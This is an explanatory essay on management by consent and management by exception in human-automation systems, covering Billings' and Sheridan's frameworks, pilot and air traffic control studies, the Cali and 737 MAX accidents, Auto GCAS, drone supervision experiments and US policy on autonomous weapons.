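# Management by consent and management by exception: from Billings' cockpit to AI agents

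## How Billings and Sheridan defined the two arrangements, 1976–1997

Management by consent and management by exception are two ways of dividing authority between a person and an automatic machine. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves, while under management by exception it acts unless a person objects. If the person does not respond, the machine does not act under consent but does act under exception. Writers on weapons and artificial intelligence draw roughly the same distinction between a human "in the loop", who must approve before the system acts, and a human "on the loop", who watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it.

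Charles Billings, who began his career as a flight surgeon, applied the two terms to aircraft in 1991 while at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. He was most concerned with two machines. An autopilot holds an aircraft to the heading, altitude or speed that the pilot selects, and a flight management system is a computer that stores the planned route and steers the autopilot along it. Billings (1991) recounts in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* that long-distance fliers already depended on autopilots in the 1930s. By the time he wrote, a crew could enter a route and leave the aircraft to fly nearly all of it. Accident rates were steady or falling, but some accidents now seemed to arise from the way pilots and automation worked together. The Air Transport Association, the trade body of the US airlines, had complained that the industry lacked a scientific basis for dividing tasks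 between pilot and machine, and Billings set out to supply one.

### Two ideas that Billings inherited

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the term "supervisory control" for work in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and steps in when needed. *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, by Olson and Wuennenberg, lists the five jobs that Sheridan gave the supervisor: planning, "teaching" the machine by entering instructions, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Management by consent and management by exception depend on different jobs in that list. Under consent, the machine waits for the person's approval before each important step. Under exception, it acts without approval, so the person can influence it only by monitoring and intervening, and won't notice anything to object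 to if they have stopped watching.

The phrase "management by exception" is older and comes from business. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace the idea to Henry Towne in 1886 and Frederick Taylor in 1911. To free managers from detail, Taylor wanted them to see only condensed reports, in which an assistant had already pointed out every unusually good or bad result. In the mid-1970s, automation researchers took up the idea and gave the assistant's job to a computer.

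Billings uses the word "exception" differently from Taylor. Taylor's exception is an unusual result, which the manager's assistant finds. In Billings' usage, the pilot "takes exception" to something the machine is doing. The pilot's job is harder than that of Taylor's manager, because nobody has necessarily pointed out the problem beforehand. Dekker and Woods also distinguish an exception from an anomaly. An anomaly is a departure from what people expect of the process itself, while an exception is a judgment that whoever is handling the process is handling it badly, or soon will be.

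In a 1985 China Airlines accident that Billings summarises, the crew noticed the anomaly, an engine losing power, but missed the exception, that they were about to lose control of the aircraft. The engine, one of four on a Boeing 747, lost power at 41,000 feet while the autopilot was flying. While the crew tried to restart it, the autopilot held one wing down to compensate, and the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and fell to 9,500 feet before he regained control. US accident investigators concluded that the autopilot had in effect masked the approaching loss of control.

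### Sheridan's ten levels

Sheridan also devised a ten-step scale, the levels of automation, on which the two arrangements are next to each other. Dekker and Woods credit it to his 1976 work. Sheridan and Verplank used it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The right-hand column below is an addition to the scale.

| Level | Who does what | If the person stays silent |
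|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything, without help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | The machine lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | The machine offers a short list | Nothing happens |
| 4 | The machine recommends one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | The machine recommends one option and carries it out if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | The machine allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
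| 7 | The machine acts, then always informs the person | The action has already begun |
| 8 | The machine acts, and informs the person only on request | The action has already begun |
| 9 | The machine acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The action has already begun |
| 10 | The machine decides and acts, ignoring the person | The action has already begun |

Level 5 is management by consent. At level 6, the machine acts unless the person vetoes the action within a time limit. At level 7, it acts first and informs the person afterwards.

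Authors differ on which levels above 5 on the scale count as management by exception. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council study of air traffic control, describes the operator at level 7 as learning of the action but unable to influence the decision. If so, only level 6 gives the operator a veto.

Others use "management by exception" more broadly. In Olson and Wuennenberg's example, a drone managed by exception begins its own manoeuvre to avoid a collision, and the operator can step in afterwards if the manoeuvre looks wrong. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of airline pilots, describes management by exception as automation that can initiate actions on its own, and keeps full automation as a separate category. The Flight Safety Foundation places cockpit automation in general at the level where the system acts and then informs the pilots, although they can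 override an autopilot. Dekker and Woods present all ten levels as options for the person managing by exception, who may take back a little control or a great deal.

Much of this disagreement matters only when nobody can undo the action. If an aircraft turns the wrong way in empty sky, the pilot can turn it back, so objecting late works nearly as well as objecting early. Only a veto beforehand protects against an irreversible action. Billings reports that the Douglas Aircraft Company, which automated much of its MD-11 airliner, declined to fully automate any task that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its flight. He thought that some of the pilot's own actions might need a confirmation step too. Twice, pilots of a twin-engine airliner had shut off the fuel to both engines shortly after takeoff, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controls.

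The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) contains a related rule for choosing a level of automation: the more uncertain and risky a task's consequences, the lower the level should be. For example, handing an aircraft over to another controller has predictable results, but sending it an instruction is riskier because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction incorrectly.

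### Billings' continuum and the start of a descent

Billings drew his own seven-step scale, with the pilot's role in mind. In direct manual control, the pilot flies unaided. Assisted manual control adds help such as a flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. In shared control, computers modify the pilot's commands. On the Airbus A320, for example, they keep bank and pitch within set limits whatever the pilot does with the stick. The next three steps are management by delegation, management by consent and management by exception. In autonomous operation, the final step, the machine follows its designers' instructions and needs no attention from the pilot.

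Billings gave the MD-11 as an example of autonomous operation. After certain failures, its computers reconfigured the affected systems and then alerted the crew. The head of MD-11 operations at Douglas said that when the designer knows what the pilot ought to do, the strategy was "don't tell him, do it". This behavior is close to level 7 on Sheridan's scale, which suggests that Billings used "exception" more narrowly than some later writers have.

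Delegation has no obvious place on Sheridan's scale, because most of the levels concern how a choice is made, and in delegation the pilot has already made it. The pilot gives a specific instruction, such as a new heading, and the autopilot follows it if it can. Billings' steps describe a working relationship, and a pilot can use several of them at once, for example by setting engine thrust by hand while the autopilot steers.

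The start of a descent shows the differences well. Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet and approaching the point where it should start down.

Under delegation, the pilot decides when to descend, selects a lower altitude and tells the autopilot to fly to it. The autopilot follows the instruction precisely, but if the pilot forgets to give it, the aircraft stays at 35,000 feet.

Under management by consent, the flight management system holds the descent plan and flies the aircraft to the planned point, but it starts down only after the pilot takes an enabling action. If the pilot is distracted, the aircraft again stays at cruising altitude. The descent will then have to be steeper or longer, but the aircraft is where everyone expects it to be.

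Under management by exception, the aircraft starts down at the planned point unless the pilot intervenes or changes the program. This saves work when the plan is right. But if an air traffic controller has just told the crew to stay level because of traffic below, and nobody has changed the program, the aircraft descends anyway. The example is fairly realistic, since Billings notes that controllers change cleared routes most often during the descent towards an airport, which is when a plan entered earlier is most likely to be out of date.

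The A320 used management by consent: it would not begin a programmed descent from cruise unless the pilot acted. Billings called this the first case he knew of in aircraft automation.

He used the term more loosely a few lines later. He wrote that, taken to its logical conclusion, management by consent includes even the yaw damper of an older aircraft, a device that continuously suppresses side-to-side swinging, because the pilots can switch it off. By the test of silence this is wrong, because a device that runs until someone switches it off is managed by exception. He counted the power to stop a machine as agreement to what it does, which is an easy mistake to make.

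### Why Billings favoured consent, and what worried him

Billings based his case for consent on the pilot's responsibility for the flight. He argued that pilots must be involved in order to command, and that to be involved they need information, including what the automation is about to do. Management by exception threatens this involvement because an aircraft that can fly for hours with little attention makes it easy for pilots to stop paying attention. Even capable and motivated pilots get tired, lose concentration or worry about personal problems. Requiring consent for each new phase of flight keeps pilots involved and aware of what the automation will do next, and gives them a chance to step in if that action is wrong for the moment.

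Billings warned that pilots resent tasks that only check whether they are still in the cockpit, and that they find ways around them. Under management by consent, a request for approval therefore has to concern something that matters to the flight, and the pilot has to see that it matters. He also insisted that consent be "informed", meaning that the person approving must understand what the machine is about to do and be able to refuse. He called for research into how to get informed consent without it becoming "perfunctory". He had no experimental results of his own, but later evidence from pilots and from users of AI agents supports his concern.

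Billings did have evidence about a related problem. Airlines had installed altitude alerts and takeoff warnings as backups for when a crew missed a step. After years of dependable service, crews came to treat these devices as their main protection. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit took off without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. The crew had not used the checklist that would have caught the error, the warning system did not sound, and 154 people died. Billings thought that having a usually reliable warning may have affected how the crew behaved. The same could happen with approvals. A pilot whose machine has been right a thousand times has little reason to study its next request. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

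Olson and Wuennenberg add that informed consent takes time, which a pilot facing a collision may not have. Under management by exception, though, an operator who may only object must still recognise what the machine is doing and why, and must have a way to intervene. Olson and Wuennenberg suspect that this may demand even more of the operator than consent does.

Billings' most concrete proposal for keeping consent informed was for flight plan changes sent from the ground. He expected a digital link between air traffic control and the flight management system, and he feared that the two computers would come to bypass the people in charge of them. He suggested that the system show pilots the consequences of a new clearance before they accept it, and that it execute no change without their active consent. He also suggested letting pilots negotiate single items, such as an altitude, instead of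 having to accept or reject the whole clearance.

He also saw a use for consent in overseeing artificial intelligence, which barely existed in cockpits. In 1991 he wrote that it was still "a promise", and he expected truly "smart" systems to reach the cockpit slowly, after long trials in places where less was at stake. Managing an electronic library might be a suitable first use. He doubted that decision-making systems should adapt with experience, because a machine that learns becomes harder to predict. He thought captains would have less confidence in such a machine than in the inexperienced copilots they already flew with, who also learn on the job, because its inner workings would be less clear to them. When such systems did arrive, they would need a long period of close monitoring, and requiring consent was one way to monitor them and limit their influence.

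Billings (1996), in a second NASA memorandum, *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, named the problems that had appeared in service since the first: complexity, autonomy, coupling and opacity, where opacity means that the machine gives its operators too little feedback. His 1997 book, *Aviation Automation*, expanded and revised these papers. It kept his 1991 definition of human-centered automation as automation designed to work cooperatively with people towards stated objectives. It also covered air traffic controllers as well as pilots, whereas the 1991 memorandum had considered air traffic control only as far as it affected aircraft.

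Two of the four problems directly affect consent. Opacity means the pilot approves something he or she cannot see properly. Coupling means a change in one place causes a change in another. Olson and Wuennenberg mention that changing an aircraft's horizontal route can have unintended effects on its climb or descent, so a pilot who approves a turn may unknowingly approve a different descent too.

### What the default is worth

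A simple model, which is only an illustration and comes from neither Billings nor Sheridan, shows how much depends on what happens when the person doesn't respond. Let *a* be the chance that the person responds in time, and *d* the chance that a person who responds spots a harmful action. Assume for now that *d* is the same in both arrangements and that people who respond always let harmless actions through.

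Under consent, a harmful action gets through only if the person responds and fails to spot the harm, so the chance of it getting through is *a*(1 − *d*). Under exception, it gets through unless the person responds and spots the harm, so the chance is 1 − *ad*. The difference is 1 − *a*, the chance that the person doesn't respond.

With *a* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.5, management by consent lets 30% of harmful actions through, and management by exception lets 70% through. Management by consent also holds up 40% of harmless actions, because nobody answers those requests. Holding up a descent may use more fuel, but in collision avoidance, where doing nothing can be the harmful choice, the delay could lead to the loss of the aircraft.

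If the person answers every request, *a* is 1 and both arrangements let half of all harmful actions through. Consent is then safer only if the request makes people notice more, so that *d* is higher under consent than under exception. Perfunctory approval lowers *d* under consent. If people respond 95% of the time, and spot half of the harmful actions under exception but only 40% under consent because they are clicking through requests, consent lets 57% of harmful actions through and exception 52.5%.

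## What pilots and controllers did under each arrangement, 1998 to the present

Researchers can test whether a request for approval makes people notice more. Wesley Olson, a US Air Force officer, and Nadine Sarter, who chaired his doctoral committee at the University of Illinois, began by asking pilots which arrangement they wanted. In their survey, published in 2000, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred management by consent and gave control as their main reason.

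Pilots leaned towards management by exception, however, when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered little. Their preference for it in unimportant tasks is easy to defend and fits the National Research Council's rule that riskier tasks call for less automation. The effect of time and workload is more troubling. Under management by exception, the flight's only protection is the pilot watching the machine, yet pilots were more willing to give up the right to be asked when they were busy and so less likely to notice a problem.

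Of the pilots, 78.2% said that the automation had surprised them at some point, and substantial numbers found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites a study of pilots flying highly computerised aircraft, in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding the automation involved reprogramming it, and far fewer involved taking manual control. This matters for management by exception because a pilot who objects to a descent often wants a different one, and has to enter it while the first is under way.

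### Clearances with a hidden conflict

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) next tested how well pilots did under management by consent, the arrangement pilots preferred. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to a series of clearances, the air traffic control instructions that permit a route or an altitude. Each descent contained a different conflict, and a pilot who noticed it could refuse the proposed action or step in. Billings had recommended a similar arrangement for flight plan changes sent from the ground, in which no change would take effect until the pilot agreed.

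The conflicts were of two kinds that Olson and Sarter (1999) had defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is at fault. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, as when a controller tells the crew to "descend" to an altitude above the one they are at. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out a sound clearance in a way the pilot did not expect, by doing less, more, or something different.

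Olson gives an example of automation doing more than the pilot asked. A controller moves an arriving flight to a parallel runway, and the pilot enters the new runway in the flight management system. Some systems then delete every altitude limit stored for the descent, because their designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction, which would require a new descent plan. The controller still expects the aircraft to respect the old limits, and a pilot who does not notice the deletion will fail to meet them.

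Pilots in the experiment often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson's account of how pilots monitor automation helps to explain this. In highly automated cockpits, pilots have moved from scanning all the instruments to checking particular indications that the system is doing what they expect. If the automation does too little, that check has a fair chance of revealing it, because the expected result is missing. But if the automation does something extra, the pilot has no reason to look where the change appears. The flight management system shows only a small part of its data at once, so the pilot also has to remember which page to open. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly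 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

This problem is more basic than the perfunctory approval that worried Billings. A pilot can read a clearance carefully, agree with all of it and still not know what he or she has approved. Here the pilot agreed to a new runway without knowing that the change included the deletion. Asking for approval more often would not help, although listing the deletion in the request might.

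In his doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control were worse at detecting conflicts, presumably because they saw less need to check what a controller sent them. Pilots with low trust in the automation also detected conflicts poorly, though one would expect them to check harder. Perhaps they also understand the automation less well and don't know where to look. If so, automation bias is only part of the explanation, and telling pilots to be more sceptical would do little good.

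Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study of equipment that automatically loaded each clearance into the flight management system and the autopilot's control panel, so pilots didn't have to enter it by hand. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to catch a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or in the wrong way. Some began troubleshooting the autopilot, which they presumed was faulty. Entering an altitude by hand probably gives the pilot a reason to compare it with the present one.

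These results come from thirty pilots of one aircraft type, so they cannot supply an error rate for airlines in general. The pilots also met a conflict on every descent, which would be extraordinary in service. After the first few, they had good reason to be on guard, which if anything should have helped them. A larger limitation is that Olson and Sarter tested only management by consent. Their experiment is good evidence that management by consent can fail, but it does not show that pilots would have caught more of the same conflicts under management by exception.

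### Cali, 1995

A Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 after its crew authorised a route without realising where it led. According to Olson, the crew had planned to fly past the airport and land towards the north, but accepted an unexpected clearance to land straight in towards the south, which left them short of time. They were then cleared to fly directly to a radio beacon named Rozo, and entered R in the flight management system. In the system's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned away from Cali towards Romeo while descending among mountains. The crew took almost a minute to realise that they were badly off course, and the aircraft hit the terrain.

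Cali only partly fits management by consent. The crew chose the waypoint themselves, so the machine was partly following an order, as in Billings' management by delegation. Still, they made the same kind of mistake as the pilots in the simulator, authorising something other than what they wanted the aircraft to do.

A human navigator would probably have asked why the captain wanted to turn away from the destination in the middle of an approach. The flight management system could not detect that the instruction was ambiguous or prompt the crew to clarify it. The error was also hard for the crew to catch, because the computer removed some navigation information from their displays when they changed the route. They were no longer sure where they were or how close the high ground was.

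### Four controllers and a silent aircraft

The most detailed study of management by exception from this period is about air traffic control. In the 1990s, US planners proposed "free flight", under which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would manage by exception, stepping in only when pilots could not resolve a conflict or the airspace became too busy. No such system existed, so Dekker and Woods invented incidents that might happen in one and asked practitioners to deal with them.

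For the incident they describe most fully, the researchers brought together four working controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, an airline pilot, and a dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground. The participants studied mock pages from future handbooks, then gathered around a picture of a future radar display showing two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft had lost its radio, and perhaps also the equipment that reported its altitude and helped it avoid other aircraft. Its crew had reported starting a climb just before the failure, so nobody could be sure of its altitude. It was flying to its airline's home base, but a crew in difficulty might choose to land somewhere nearer.

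The controllers could not agree on what the silent aircraft would do. They then discussed ways to intervene, starting with the most drastic. One wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft at once and keep them five miles apart, but another participant thought this would be "a mad scramble". They considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but the messages would flood a busy controller. Taking control of only the leading aircraft would leave them mixed in with others still choosing their own paths, and might make things worse. The controllers could warn everyone about the silent aircraft, but could say little about where it was going. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all, and another suggested that the incoming pilots would see it better on their own displays.

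Dekker and Woods concluded that management by exception puts the controller in a double bind. A controller who intervenes early can't yet tell which aircraft the problem will affect, and so has to restrict many of them. This slows traffic and adds to the controller's work, and pilots who see no danger may resist. A controller who waits has better evidence but less time to solve the problem, and has to give detailed orders to a few aircraft in a hurry while the situation gets worse.

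Their distinction between an anomaly and an exception explains why the evidence takes so long to appear. Everyone knew from the start that the radio failure was an anomaly. Whether it was also an exception depended on how well the pilots around the silent aircraft would cope, which nobody could tell from a radar screen.

An alarm that sounds when some measurement, such as the predicted distance between two aircraft, crosses a limit moves the decision about when to intervene from the controller to the person who set the limit. The dilemma remains, because a cautious limit produces warnings before there is anything worth acting on, while a looser one brings the controller in when the situation has already deteriorated. Dekker and Woods would prefer a machine that continuously reports how much effort it needs to keep things on target, so that its supervisor can look into the difficulty before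 having to take over. In the China Airlines accident, such a report would have shown the crew how hard the autopilot was working to keep the wings level.

Dekker and Woods doubted that experience would help much. After a close call, a controller is likely to intervene earlier next time. But a controller who intervenes early can't tell whether the problem was real, and if nothing bad happens for long enough, may go back to waiting.

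The study identifies difficulties that designers should expect, but it can't show how often supervisors would get stuck in this way, because it had only four controllers and used a deliberately hard incident. The radar pictures were static, and there was no hard time limit. Experienced controllers failed to agree even with time to talk, so haste can't have been the cause. But a controller working alone with only a minute to decide would have had to do something, and it might have been good enough.

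The controllers' experience is also an imperfect match for supervising automation, because they were supervising people, and a pilot who is doing something puzzling can usually answer a question about it. For automation, Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on the Hoogovens steelworks, where supervisors of newly automated plants had trouble seeing what the process was doing. They did not know how their own actions would interfere with the automatic corrections, and they often let problems escalate. Because the report describes real work, it suggests that the hesitation was not caused by laboratory conditions.

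### The 737 MAX

In the first of the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots did not know about the software they needed to overrule. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It was meant to make the new aircraft handle like the previous model. Barshi, Degani and colleagues reconstruct the accidents in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, drawing on the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators' reports.

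Lion Air flight 610 took off in Indonesia in October 2018 with a faulty sensor on its left side. The sensor sent false readings to MCAS and to the captain's stall warning, which shook his control column throughout the flight. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain used a thumb switch to move the stabilizer back after each of 21 activations, but never told the first officer what he was doing. When he handed over the controls, the first officer did not correct strongly enough, and the aircraft dived into the water.

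MCAS acted unless the crew intervened, and by that measure it was an extreme form of management by exception. The captain could stop it, but only until it next activated. Because the crew did not know MCAS existed, they could object only to its effects.

Pulling back on the control column, a natural way for a pilot to object, did not stop MCAS. On a 737, pulling back normally cuts off the electric motor if the motor is driving the nose down. MCAS had to be able to act while the pilot was pulling back, so the designers disabled the cut-off whenever MCAS was active. Because pulling back would still stop a faulty autopilot, a pilot who did not know which system was responsible could not predict whether it would work.

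Knowing about the system was not enough either. The crew of the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX that crashed in March 2019 supposedly knew about MCAS and had refreshed their training in how to disable it.

Management by consent might have saved the Lion Air flight. The aircraft was in no danger of stalling, so if MCAS had needed approval to lower the nose and nobody had answered, the aircraft would have kept flying. But the crew might well have approved, because a stall warning was shaking the captain's controls and pilots learn to lower the nose in a stall.

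### The F-16's automatic recovery

Doing nothing is dangerous when a fighter pilot is diving towards the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions. Many of the aircraft had no faults. Some pilots pass out because a hard turn can drain blood from the head. Others become disoriented, or concentrate so closely on a target that they forget the ground.

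The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began the recovery while he was unconscious, and he came round in time to add to the pull himself. He could not have answered a request for approval when the recovery had to begin, so in the earlier model *a*, the chance that the person responds in time, was zero.

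The US Air Force has used the automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16s since 2014. On 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The same article reported that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin's product page gives the same numbers next to plans for 2019 and 2020, so the count may be some years old and the true total higher. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service is still extending and upgrading the system on its F-16s. The US Navy is to begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

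Auto GCAS avoids the dilemma that Dekker and Woods found in alarms. It waits until the last instant, when a warning would come too late for a person to use. This works because the system flies the recovery itself. Waiting also keeps it from interfering with pilots who are flying low on purpose and intend to pull up in time. Frequent interference would give them a reason to switch it off.

MCAS also acted without the pilots' consent, but it relied on a faulty sensor and kept pushing down the nose of an aircraft that was flying safely. Auto GCAS has a narrower job, and its developers could test it by repeatedly flying at the ground. By autumn 2010 they had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. Pilots know it is on their aircraft, and they can override it. But it depends on satellite navigation and an accurate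 terrain map, so bad data could make it act wrongly too.

The number of saves comes from organisations that developed or use the system and have an interest in a high figure. It is still fairly convincing, because the system acts so late that a pilot who has not already begun to pull up has very little chance of doing so in time, or no chance if unconscious.

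## Drones and autonomous weapons, 2002–2026

Olson and Sarter tested only management by consent, but drone researchers have compared it directly with management by exception. A single Predator needed a crew of two at the time, and the researchers wanted to know whether one person could run several drones at once.

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had twelve people search for targets with one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Some received computer advice that was always correct and others received advice that was correct 95% of the time, but nobody told them which. According to Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, management by consent appeared to produce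 the best performance scores, the most trust and the highest ratings for situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). When the advice was less reliable, people's trust fell as the number of drones rose, but it improved if they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, reported nearly the opposite. They also noted that Ruff's group found no difference between the arrangements in a second experiment, in 2004.

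### One operator, four armed drones

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, twelve participants each supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy enemy air-defence targets on a tight timetable. They worked in four groups of three, each with a different kind of computer support. The first group had a table of times, and the second had a coloured timeline. The third had the timeline and a computer that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. These three groups armed and fired the weapons themselves. In the fourth group, which managed by exception, the computer armed and fired whenever a drone met preset rules, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

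Everyone completed a quiet session with seven unexpected events, such as a new threat or a drone failure, and a busy one with thirteen. The kind of support made no significant difference to performance in the quiet session, but in the busy one the people with recommendations did significantly worse than everyone else. The exception group had the highest scores overall, though not significantly higher than those of the people with only a table or a timeline. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) add in their full account of the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, that the exception group's drones spent the least time waiting for attention and that its operators best understood what was happening at the moment.

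Cummings and Mitchell regard the recommendations as the closest thing in their experiment to management by consent, and so as evidence against Ruff's result, but the comparison is weak. They left out level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where the machine acts once the person approves, because they thought it too similar to the levels on either side. The recommendations also concerned the timetable, and the operators' trouble came from a button for asking commanders to postpone an attack. Although a request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed and a last-minute one was certain to fail, operators kept asking until the last moment and neglected their other drones. This is good evidence that advice about the distant future can distract a busy person, but we can learn little from it about asking for approval before firing.

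Commanders sometimes removed a target from the list and alerted the operator with a text message and a sound. The operator then had to stop any drone that was going to strike that target. Participants wrongly destroyed eight of these targets, seven of them in busy sessions. The exception group destroyed more of them than the groups with the timeline or the recommendations did. Cummings and Mitchell took this as a sign of automation bias, because the operators seemed content to let the computer fire without checking its targets against the updated list.

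But people with only the table did about as badly, and automation bias can't explain their errors because they fired every weapon themselves. There were also so few errors in total that the differences between groups were far from statistically significant. If the kind of support had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 88% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether management by exception caused more wrongful strikes.

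Mitchell and colleagues also found that when people in the exception group correctly stopped an attack, they used the veto box in only five of thirteen cases. In the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Pilots in the research that Olson cites also tended to object to automation by reprogramming it.

### The work of noticing

The drone experiments agree more on the demands on operators' attention than on which arrangement is best. The exception group had far less to do than the people working from a table, but response times to commanders' questions suggested that both groups had about equally little attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues think that people who no longer fired the weapons had to work harder to keep track of events. Across all groups, operators' failure to notice that a drone needed help accounted for 63% of the time drones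 spent waiting for help in quiet sessions and 72% in busy ones.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) estimates how many drones one person can control. Under management by exception, the estimate fell by 36% when it included delays caused by lost situation awareness.

Requiring consent did not guarantee that operators paid attention, either. Cummings and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Dunlap's team in which the computer proposed plans for four, six or eight armed drones, and the operator could accept, reject or replace each one. Operators became "attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", the perfunctory approval that Billings had feared, and at higher levels of automation they destroyed more things that were not targets.

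Later experiments have not settled whether management by consent or management by exception works better. *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) compared the two on a drone simulator, using pilots, air traffic controllers and people trained in human factors. It found no significant differences in performance, workload or situation awareness.

Ruff and Calhoun (2013) report in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* that participants at the US Air Force Research Laboratory took longer to plan routes when automation was high, because they stopped to check an aid that they knew could be wrong. When people supervised two tasks in sequence, they performed better if both tasks had a similar level of automation than if one was highly automated and the other was not. With mixed levels, they sometimes acted on a false belief about what the automation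 was set to do. A designer who requires consent for risky tasks and uses management by exception for safe ones, as the National Research Council's rule might suggest, therefore risks leaving the operator unsure which tasks will wait for approval.

### In, on and out of the loop

Campaigners and officials discuss much the same choice in different terms. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by whether the human is in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, the last meaning that the weapon needs no human input.

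In 2012 the U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. That version defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets after activation "without further intervention by a human operator", as *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes it. The definition includes "human-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

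The department revised the directive in January 2023. The only change to the definition was the removal of "human" before "operator", according to Human Rights Watch (2023), the campaign group that had published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Supervised weapons became "operator-supervised" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

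Semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to management by consent, and supervised ones to management by exception. In their drone research, Cummings and Mitchell cite both Billings' 1997 book and Sheridan and Verplank, and Sheridan co-wrote the full account of their experiment. The directive's definitions, however, use neither Billings' terms nor Sheridan's levels. They seem to run parallel to the aviation work, though the match is loose in two places.

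When an operator approves a group of targets, it can be unclear whether the operator has consented to each attack. Suppose an operator selects a column of tanks and launches a missile that picks out one tank when it arrives. The operator has consented to an attack on the column, but if the operator then says nothing, the missile hits a tank that no person chose individually. Whether this counts as consent depends on whether the action in question is attacking the column or attacking that tank.

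Approval in advance can also go out of date. The drones in Cummings and Mitchell's exception group attacked only targets that people had already put on a list, so under the directive they would arguably be semi-autonomous, although the operator managed them by exception. All eight wrongful strikes in the experiment hit targets that someone had approved and later withdrawn. The directive partly addresses this danger by forbidding a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from selecting new targets if it loses its communications link, but nobody can withdraw approval for the old targets while the link is down.

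The veto is the other loose match. At level 6 on Sheridan's scale, the operator has a set time to object before the machine acts. The directive's definition requires only that an operator can override a supervised weapon, and it sets no minimum time for doing so before each shot. A crew that can stop the second missile but not the first still has an override in this sense.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

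During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues write that the Patriot system used management by exception and that operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's choice. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators admitted they had too little training in a very complex system. Cummings and colleagues classify the shootings as cases of automation bias.

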